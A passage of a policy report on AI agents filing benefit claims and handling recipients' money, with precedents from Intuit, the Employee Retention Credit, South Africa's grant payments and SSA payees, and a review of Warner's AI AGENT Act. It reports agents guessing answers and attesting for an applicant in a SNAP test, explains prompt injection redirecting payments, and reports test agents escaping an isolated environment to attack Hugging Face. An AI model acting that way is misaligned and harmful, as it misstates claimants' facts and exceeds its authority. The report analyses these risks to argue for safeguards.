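Some governments are trying to make their services usable by agents instead. Boston's chief information officer told the Burnes Center at Northeastern University that the city is experimenting with ways to do this. *RADAR* (2026) proposes scoring government websites on how well agents can use them, by sending an agent to get a copy of a birth certificate. A site that blocks agents from entering gets the lowest mark for access, and one that waives its bot checks for agents with a verified identity can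 get the highest. For benefits, a claim process with short fixed fields, a digital identity check and a limit of one claim per person would stop most flooding without making anyone travel to an office.

American states are also adopting AI to process claims. *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (Axios, June 2026) reported that Florida lawmakers had budgeted for an AI system to check eligibility for food aid, and that New Hampshire was working with Google's Gemini on unemployment claims. Stricter work requirements and more frequent eligibility checks start in 2027, so states will have more forms to read just as claimants get help filling them out. Advocates told Axios they saw little evidence of safeguards. Kevin De Liban, who successfully sued Arkansas over an algorithm that cut home care, said the state used it for more than a year and a half before anyone on its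 staff could explain how it worked.

### Errors on the form

AI agents can file claims quickly, but they can also make mistakes. In April 2026, Propel's *Can AI Agents Help People Apply for SNAP?* reported a test of two consumer products, ChatGPT Agent and Claude Cowork, on the online food aid forms of California and Florida. Propel invented an applicant, Jane Smith, with no income, $5,000 in the bank and a rent of $1,000 a month, and asked each agent to fill in the form without submitting it.

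ChatGPT and Claude both found the right website and started the right application. Jane's phone number had one digit too many, and both agents entered the first ten digits without asking her about it, even though Claude had noticed the mistake. Propel had not given them her Social Security number, so when the form asked for it, ChatGPT wrote that she didn't have one and Claude wrote that she had applied for one. Both agents guessed answers to questions that could affect her eligibility or benefit amount, and both ticked the box confirming that she had read the legal statement. Neither finished within an hour without help.

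The agents did some things well. ChatGPT uploaded a bank document through awkward menus, and Claude pointed out that the balance in the document didn't match the form, which a tired applicant might have missed. Propel calls the exercise exploratory. It covered two products, two states and one imaginary household, which is too few to show how often agents make mistakes.

Even rare mistakes add up on a long form. If an agent gets each of 60 questions right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, 55% of its forms will have no errors. At 99.9% per question, 94% will. Many errors would be harmless, but a wrong phone number could make Jane miss the call for her interview, and if the agent guessed her income, the state might later treat the guess as fraud. Michigan's system flagged tens of thousands of people for fraud on weaker grounds.

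Models have changed since the spring of 2026, and the best evidence on newer ones concerns whether they ask users for missing information instead of guessing. *Fara-1.5* (2026), a June paper on training agents to use computers, gives an example of an agent that reached a required question it had no answer for, asked the user, and entered the reply word for word. This is only one example, so it doesn't show how often agents do this.

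*PersonaCUABench* (October 2026) measured how often AI agents asked clarifying questions across many tasks in which simulated users left out some of their requirements. On tasks that involved finding information, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra asked one 23% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did so 11.8% of the time. No other model asked one more than 5% of the time. Of the 609 questions the models asked, 53% were about something the user had already told them, and only 24% were about something the user had left out.

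When a task required an action, such as filling in a form, agents asked a question in 78% of cases if the user wanted to review the work first, and in 16% if the user simply told them to act. Nadine, in a hurry for money, would probably just tell the agent to apply. An agent built for benefits could make a review the normal last step. Propel's *How should AI agents help people manage benefits?* recommends something close to this, in which agents prepare the form and the applicant checks every answer that affects eligibility, reads the legal text and signs. It also recommends that agents mark the form as AI-assisted, so that states can see whether such claims fail more often.

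### Companies that filed for other people

Companies filed claims in bulk long before AI agents could. In 2015 Intuit, which makes the tax software TurboTax, launched a tool called Benefit Assist. Intuit says it offered 30 million Americans a way to check whether they qualified for food aid and other benefits. This was sensible, because a tax return already contains most of the information about a household's income. But according to Propel, Intuit also submitted the applications by fax, naming itself as the applicants' representative.

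The USDA Food and Nutrition Service, the federal agency in charge of food aid, learned about the tool from states that had started to receive the forms. Its *Guidance to State Agencies on processing SNAP Applications Submitted by Intuit (TurboTax)* (2015) mentions that some forms might contain only symbols. The agency told states that they had to process any form with a name, an address and a signature, and that it had no power to make Intuit stop. Intuit stopped sending applications on January 30, 2015.

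In February, North Carolina DHHS told county offices in *Turbo Tax Applications* (2015) that the tool seemed to show people the wrong benefit amount. Some households that already got food aid were applying again to try to get the amount shown. The state had also discovered that the tool was back and now sent people to the state's own website, although Intuit had promised to let the state review the system first. An AI agent that told a million people the wrong amount would create the same extra work, and the three-item rule would still prevent a state from ignoring the forms.

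The second precedent, a tax credit that Congress created during the pandemic for employers who kept workers on their payrolls, cost far more. GAO's *COVID-19 Relief* (2026) reports that the Internal Revenue Service processed nearly 5 million claims and that employers had received about $283 billion by June 2025. The credit had been expected to cost $55 billion, according to Fortune (2024). The payout was more than triple the estimate Congress had when it extended the program in 2021, according to Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Closes Out $283 Billion in Employee Retention Credit Claims* (2026). The cost rose partly because Congress made the credit larger and let more employers claim it.

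Much of the rest came from vague rules and the firms that exploited them. A business qualified if a government order had "fully or partially suspended" its operations, but the law didn't define a suspension or an order, and nobody kept a central list of local orders. Promoters persuaded employers to file doubtful claims, and some told them they had nothing to lose. This was nearly true, because the tax agency couldn't fine employers for a false claim to this credit until July 2025. GAO adds that the vague rules also discouraged cautious employers who may well have qualified.

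The tax agency didn't stop processing new claims until September 2023. Employers received 83% of the refunds in 2022 or later, after unemployment had returned to its earlier level. In 2025 Congress canceled many late claims that were still pending and set penalties for promoters who hadn't checked that their clients qualified. Nobody knows how much of the $283 billion was improper, because the tax agency never made the estimate that the law required.

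AI agents would make this business cheaper to run. Suppose a firm keeps 20% of the first year of Nadine's insurance, or $1,440, whenever a claim succeeds. If a clerk's work on each form costs $100, the firm loses money unless at least 7% of its claims succeed. If an agent files each form for $1, the firm breaks even when one claim in 1,440 succeeds, so it has little reason to turn anyone away. Rules on such fees would slow the firms without adding questions to Nadine's form. The Netherlands did something similar when it stopped go-betweens from collecting fees on certain objections to property valuations.

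### What each plan would give agents to file

A universal cash floor with a complete list of recipients would leave agents very little to do. *When AI floods government services*, an analysis from the Dutch research organization TNO Vector, points out that a government can eliminate filing by paying eligible people automatically. People would still need to report a missing payment, a new bank account or a name left off the list. Agents would help with these reports, and a limit of one registration per person would keep the volume down, although the office would have to verify that each person was real.

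A public-fund dividend could work the same way, unless Congress required an application every year, as Alaska does. Even then, more claims might not raise the total cost. Alaska's original formula divides a fixed sum among everyone who qualifies, so more claims would make each check smaller. If the dividend were instead a fixed dollar amount per person, every additional claim would raise the total cost.

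Lump-sum grants of the kind GiveDirectly pays involve almost no filing, because its staff find the recipients. Many recipients also have no access to an AI agent. In rural Togo, only a third of women had a phone. But if a rich country offered a large grant by application, one successful form might bring $36,000, and the office would have no later payments to stop if it discovered a mistake.

Displacement insurance has nearly every feature that attracts a flood of claims. The payment is large, claimants have to prove why they lost their work, and much of the proof is free text. Losing a job "because of AI" is about as hard to define as having a business "partially suspended," and neither has a central record. An agent could write a persuasive letter for Nadine, for the translator who lost half her clients, and for somebody whose employer closed for reasons unrelated to AI. If the employer's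 contributions depended on the outcome, it could have an agent write the reply. Caseworkers would then have to choose between two well-written letters, with no better evidence than before.

If the insurance paid for any lost job, which payroll records can confirm, most of that argument would disappear. Nadine's claim would need only her identity and perhaps a bank account, and a longer letter wouldn't improve it. Freelancers would still have to send invoices, so the office would need most of its staff to handle their claims. Legislators should also budget for nearly everyone entitled to the insurance to claim it. If they fund it for 60% take-up, they will probably have to cut payments or make claiming harder in the middle of a wave of layoffs.

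## AI agents that control a recipient's account or money

An agent that only fills in forms can delay Nadine's payment or cause the office to refuse it. An agent that can log in to her claim and her bank account could also pay her rent, change where the office sends her money, or sign her up for a loan. This would help people who find banking difficult, but anyone who makes, controls or tricks the agent could take their money.

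### What a login proves

A benefits office normally confirms a recipient's identity when she opens an account, then uses a code or passkey at each login to check that the same person has returned. *When an AI Agent Acts on Behalf of a Resident*, by SpruceID, a company that sells identity systems to governments, points out that neither check covers delegation, in which a person authorizes someone else, or software, to act for them within stated limits.

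Suppose Nadine asks her agent to report a new address, and the agent also changes her bank details. Both changes come through her login, so the office accepts both. If she complains, the office's records will attribute the change in bank details to her. The same would happen if she told the agent to stop, but it still had her login and changed her bank details later.

SpruceID describes a permission that would be separate from the login. Nadine would prove her identity, then name the agent, the task and the limits. The agent would get a digital credential that carries those limits, and the office would check it before acting on any request. The office's log would record both Nadine and the agent. The permission would expire on a set date, and she could cancel it sooner. SpruceID hopes to sell such systems, but the gap it describes follows from how logins work. By its account, no government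 runs such a system at scale, and NIST's work (NIST is the US standards agency) is still at the design stage.

An agent could present a credential that proves only that a resident with a confirmed identity authorized a claim. Making every agent send its owner's full identity with every request would be a quicker fix, but SpruceID warns that this would let governments link a person's benefits, licenses and records requests into one profile.

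### Tricked agents

The evidence on lost money comes from people, companies and older software that handled benefits for others. The failures described here are still forecasts for AI agents that control benefit money.

An agent has to read emails, letters and web pages, and the language model inside it sometimes can't tell the owner's instructions from the text it is reading. Attackers can exploit this by planting instructions in that text, which is called prompt injection. The US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warns that prompt injection could lead shopping agents to make unauthorized purchases or reveal confidential information. A fake notice claiming to be from a benefits office might similarly lead an agent to redirect a payment.

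AI agents have already exceeded their authority in other settings. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that agents it was testing had escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. About 700 agents carried out the attack. The incident did not involve consumer products or benefit payments, but it is a good reason not to rely on instructions alone to limit what an agent can do.

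Human staff also make unauthorized changes. The US Social Security Administration (SSA) used to let people change their bank details by phone if they could recite personal information that the agency held. Its inspector general estimated that staff had misdirected $2.2 million after making changes without proper authorization, a tiny share of the $1.5 trillion the agency pays out each year, according to NTD's *Social Security Misdirected an Estimated $2.2 Million in Benefit Payments, Audit Reveals* (2025). But a message that fools one copy of an AI agent would probably fool many others, while a thief has to fool phone staff one call at a time.

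### A payment company that also sold loans

The company that runs an agent could also profit from recipients without stealing anything, as South Africa's experience shows. In 2012 its social security agency gave Cash Paymaster Services (CPS) a five-year contract worth 10 billion rand to pay the country's social grants, according to Corruption Watch, an anti-corruption group. CPS belonged to Net1, which also owned or held stakes in businesses that sold loans, insurance and mobile airtime.

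The Mail & Guardian reported that those businesses could see recipients' account histories and grant details, so they could sign up customers without paperwork and with almost no risk of bad loans. Lenders could collect from the money that arrived in each account every month. Abrahams-Fayker's *Privatization and Profits in South Africa* gives the view of the human rights group Black Sash, which accused Net1 of sharing the biometric data recipients provided when they registered.

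In October 2016, a writer for Corruption Watch met a mother at a pay point who was due a child grant of 350 rand. A CPS official had told her she would get 26 cents after deductions, but CPS ran out of coins and she got nothing. She set off for Net1's loan office to borrow money for food.

The Center for Human Rights and Global Justice at New York University found that the same CPS employee might pay out grants, take complaints on the agency's behalf and sell loans. CPS also paid the grants outside the national payment system, so bank regulators could not see unauthorized deductions by Net1's subsidiaries. In 2014 the minister of social development demanded that Net1 stop lending to recipients, and Net1 refused (Steyn 2014, *Cashing in on social grants*). Net1 denied behaving improperly, according to TechCentral.

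An AI agent's provider would also know when Nadine's $600 arrives and what she usually spends it on, and it could move the money. It might recommend a partner's loan first or charge a fee on each payment. A 2% fee would cost her only $12 a month, which she might not notice, but it would bring in $720 million a year from 5 million recipients. Davis Wright Tremaine also expects sellers to try to persuade agents instead of people.

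Black Sash asked the South African government for a ring-fenced account that would protect grants from immediate loss through unlawful deductions, the Daily Maverick reported. The objection to such limits, according to the London School of Economics (LSE), is that South Africans fought for the right to these payments and should be free to borrow against them. That is a fair objection to banning all loans against grants, but a weak one to a rule that the company paying the grants may not also lend, because recipients could still borrow from someone else, perhaps at a lower price. LSE notes that these loans were low-risk but lenders did not price them that way. Interest rates were capped, but lenders added fees.

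### When the helper disappears

South Africa's agency also depended entirely on CPS and could not reach its own recipients, which made the contractor hard to drop. A widely used AI agent could create the same dependence. It might go offline, its maker might go bankrupt, or a fraud filter might close thousands of accounts at once. Recipients would then be unable to buy food if the agent held their money, and those who relied on it only to track deadlines would miss renewals. If 2 million recipients relied on one agent and 1% of them had a deadline on the day it failed, 20,000 people would be at risk of losing their payments.

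Companies have shut down older software that benefit recipients used. Propel writes that when Intuit closed its benefits tool in 2015, it left many families without information about their benefits.

People can also lose payments when a human who manages their money dies. The Social Security Administration (SSA) appoints representative payees, people or organizations that receive and manage benefits for someone who can't. When a payee dies, the agency can usually pay the person directly while it looks for a replacement, but the law forbids this for children under 15 and adults whom a court has found incompetent. SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Benefits Withheld Pending the Selection of a Representative Payee* (2025) reports an audit of 100 people whose benefits the agency had withheld at some point while it looked for a payee. In 43 cases, the agency had restarted or closed the benefits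 without paying the withheld money, which had gone unpaid for an average of 51 months. In 39 of those cases the payee had died, and the computer system had no alert for that. The auditors estimated that the agency owed about 5,100 people a total of $10.9 million.

### A weaker agent on one side

An employer that disputes Nadine's claim can pay for the strongest model, while she may have only a free one. Her agent might overlook the best argument, miss a better offer or accept a refusal too easily. She wouldn't know what a stronger agent could have got her, so she would have no reason to switch. If a strong agent won 55% of appeals and a weak one 45%, using the weak one would cost her $720 on average in an appeal over a year of payments.

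These percentages are invented. This is the most speculative of the failures because the older programs offer no close precedent. The loss would be small in a scheme that relies on payroll records, where a persuasive letter has little effect.

### Relatives and abusers

Suppose a recipient has early dementia and her son sets up an AI agent on her phone. He could use it to steal her money even if it does exactly what it is told, because he gives the instructions. Social Security's representative payees, who manage benefits for other people, are the best guide to how often relatives misuse this kind of control. In the 2024 fiscal year, about 5.7 million payees managed $81.4 billion for 7.7 million people, and family members served more than 85% of those people, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security Administration Representative Payees* (2025).

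Most payees do the job well. The National Research Council's *Improving the Social Security Representative Payee Program* (2007) drew on interviews with more than 5,000 payees and about 2,500 of the people they served. Almost 95% of the people served were satisfied with their payee.

But the official estimate of misuse, less than 0.01%, was far too low. The SSA's inspector general had audited small random samples and found no misuse. The council's committee instead picked 76 payees with traits it thought misusers would share, and sent an auditor and a social scientist to interview them. They found 16 misusers and 17 more possible cases. The committee estimated that about 7,000 (0.2%) of the 3.5 million payees in its study were misusers and that another 7,000 might be. The study left out the largest organizations.

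The agency's yearly accounting form did not uncover misuse, because a payee could enter plausible numbers and hear nothing more. When a relative or neighbor reported suspected misuse, staff often just changed the payee and noted "more suitable payee found," so no misuse went on record.

Sixteen years later the agency still investigated poorly. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Allegations of Representative Payees' Misuse of Benefits* (2023) estimated that staff had failed to investigate 12,050 of 14,877 pending allegations properly or on time. Meanwhile the agency paid the accused payees about $186 million, or roughly $15,000 each. Some of the accusations were surely false, so this figure is the amount at risk, not the amount stolen. One of the agency's ten regions had only four undecided allegations from 2011 to 2022, while the others averaged 5,425. An employee said one region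 requested lists of cases more than a year old.

An AI agent would keep a better record than the yearly form that payees file with the Social Security Administration (SSA), since it could log every payment. But if a recipient's son set up the account, the log would go to him. The SSA investigates people who apply to be payees, including their criminal records and any past misuse of benefits, and generally bars creditors, whereas nobody would check the son before he installed an app.

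### Rules for agents

Each failure needs its own protection, and Congress and benefits offices could adopt most of them without waiting for better AI.

| Failure | Evidence so far | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| A tricked agent redirects a payment | Observed with phone staff, forecast for agents | The agent has no power to change bank details |
| The provider steers spending or charges fees | Observed in South Africa, forecast for agents | The provider may not sell to recipients |
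| The provider fails or closes accounts | Observed with payees and older software, forecast for agents | Recipients keep their own login, and a phone line and office stay open |
| A weaker agent gets a worse result | Forecast only | Eligibility depends on records, not on arguments |
| A relative or abuser controls the agent | Observed with payees, forecast for agents | Someone independent talks to the recipient alone |

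Propel compares AI agents to three kinds of people who already help with claims. Assisters, such as food aid outreach workers, explain programs and prepare forms without legal liability. Preparers, such as paid tax preparers, are responsible for what they submit. Representatives act fully in the applicant's place and take on the legal risk. Propel reasons that because US law doesn't let software bear liability, AI agents should be assisters and follow the rule "Assist, don't sign." It also says that users should always be able to reach their own accounts directly, and that removing an agent should not make it harder for them to manage their cases.

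This works well for claims but doesn't cover spending. An agent that pays Nadine's rent acts in her place, as a representative does. The company behind it could accept liability even though the software can't, but Propel's rules don't require the company to do so.

The US Treasury has long required more than a general power of attorney, a document that lets one person make decisions for another, to cash someone's regular benefit checks. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security* (2025), the Treasury requires a special power of attorney that describes the payment and states that it doesn't transfer the right to receive the payment. The Treasury reasoned that a general power is easier to abuse and that a special one shows clear intent. Although Nadine never signed anything, an AI agent with her login can do more than a general power of attorney would allow.

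A permission modeled on the special power might let Nadine's agent see her payments and pay her landlord up to $900 a month until December 31, but not change the account where the office sends her money. A scammer who fooled the agent could not redirect her payment or collect anything from her account. Nadine would change her bank details herself, and the office would confirm the change by phone or letter before acting on it.

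### Senator Warner's bill

The most detailed proposal in Congress is a bill by Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. He released a draft in June 2026 and introduced the bill on July 21, the day OpenAI reported that its agents had taken part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

The *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, a draft bill from Senator Mark Warner's office, would require large online platforms to let users appoint an agent whose authority is limited in scope and easy to revoke. The agent could not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause reasonably foreseeable harm, or go against the user's instructions or reasonable expectations. It would have to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, keep records of its actions, and get the user's express permission before passing its authority to another agent. Companies could not escape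 these duties through their terms of service. They would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which could remove them for violations.

A duty of loyalty would probably have outlawed much of what South African recipients complained about. It would still leave room for steering, since the *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* from Senator Mark Warner's office suggests that agents could earn money from affiliate links as long as they put the user's interests first. It may be hard to tell whether an agent did so. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, notes that an honest mistake about what a user wants can look the same as self-dealing, and that nobody can yet get a reliable account of why an agent acted as it did. For benefit money, a record of what the agent did would settle many disputes, because Nadine needs to know where the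 $600 went more than why. The duty of loyalty doesn't help Nadine's mother, though, because her agent is loyal to someone else.

The draft bill also seems not to cover most benefit claims. It applies to consumer services with more than 50 million US customers and doesn't mention government offices. A state's unemployment website could refuse to deal with agents, and an agent that dealt only with that website or a small bank would probably owe its user none of these duties.

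Enforcement could cause the kind of mass cutoff described earlier. If the FTC removed a company from the register, everyone who relied on its agent would lose access to the large platforms at once. A platform could also shut an agent out for security reasons, and the agent's maker would have a provisional 14 days to fix the problem while users waited to regain access.

### Who pays for the mistake

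Davis Wright Tremaine's main criticism is that the bill doesn't settle when an agent's actions legally bind its user, or who bears the loss when an agent acts without authority. The draft holds a company responsible for a "pattern or practice" of violations, so the company might face no consequences for a single stolen payment, and even a fine wouldn't replace Nadine's $600.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, used a hearing on September 30, 2026, to promote a planned bill that would make technology companies liable for attacks by AI agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Liability for attacks would fit the Hugging Face case better than a case in which an agent sent a payment to the wrong account by mistake.

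A simple rule would make the provider repay any money its agent moved, unless the provider could show that the recipient had approved the transfer. The provider keeps the records and can fix the software, while the recipient can do neither. If agents misdirected one payment in 10,000, the losses would average 6 cents for each $600 payment. If they misdirected one in 100, the losses would average $6, and companies would have a strong reason to improve their agents or stop letting them move money. Charities that offer free agents might not be able to afford even the smaller cost at first, so a government might have to insure them.

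### What a ban would cost

Banning agents as a precaution would most hurt people who are ill, disabled or caring for someone else, because they are the least able to spend hours on paperwork. Propel reports that 17 million people lost Medicaid for procedural reasons after the pandemic protections ended. Some had probably stopped qualifying, but others were still eligible and lost their health insurance because of paperwork.

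Many people who need an official helper to manage their money don't have one. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2016 study of retirees aged 70 or over with dementia or mild cognitive impairment. About 63% had given someone power of attorney over their health care, but only 9% of those with dementia and 2% of those with mild impairment had a representative payee. Someone who needs help with health decisions may not need help with money, so the gap between these figures may overstate the shortage. Still, the National Research Council found that suitable payees are hard to find for people who are homeless or have mental illness, addictions or severe disabilities.

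An agent can't replace a payee for someone who no longer understands what she is authorizing. The SSA lets people name up to three preferred payees in case they need one later. Nadine's mother could likewise set up an agent while she is well, choose its limits, and name Nadine to receive a copy of its records. Her son then couldn't change the limits or hide the payments without Nadine finding out.

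A ban would also be hard to enforce, because an agent that uses its owner's login looks like its owner. People who asked for permission would lose their agents, while others would hand over their passwords, giving agents access with no limits or expiry date and leaving no record of who did what. A ban would also conflict with federal policy, since the White House's March 2026 framework for AI, which Propel quotes, says states should not burden people's use of AI for anything they could lawfully do without it.

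If recipients who used agents lost money as rarely as the people in the payee study, a ban on agents would protect between two and four people in every thousand and take help away from the rest. Nobody knows whether losses would be that rare, and one flaw could affect all of a company's users in the same week. Letting agents read letters, track deadlines and prepare forms exposes recipients to little of that danger. Agents could be allowed to move money later, with small limits at first, once the office can check an agent's permission and the law specifies who repays a loss.
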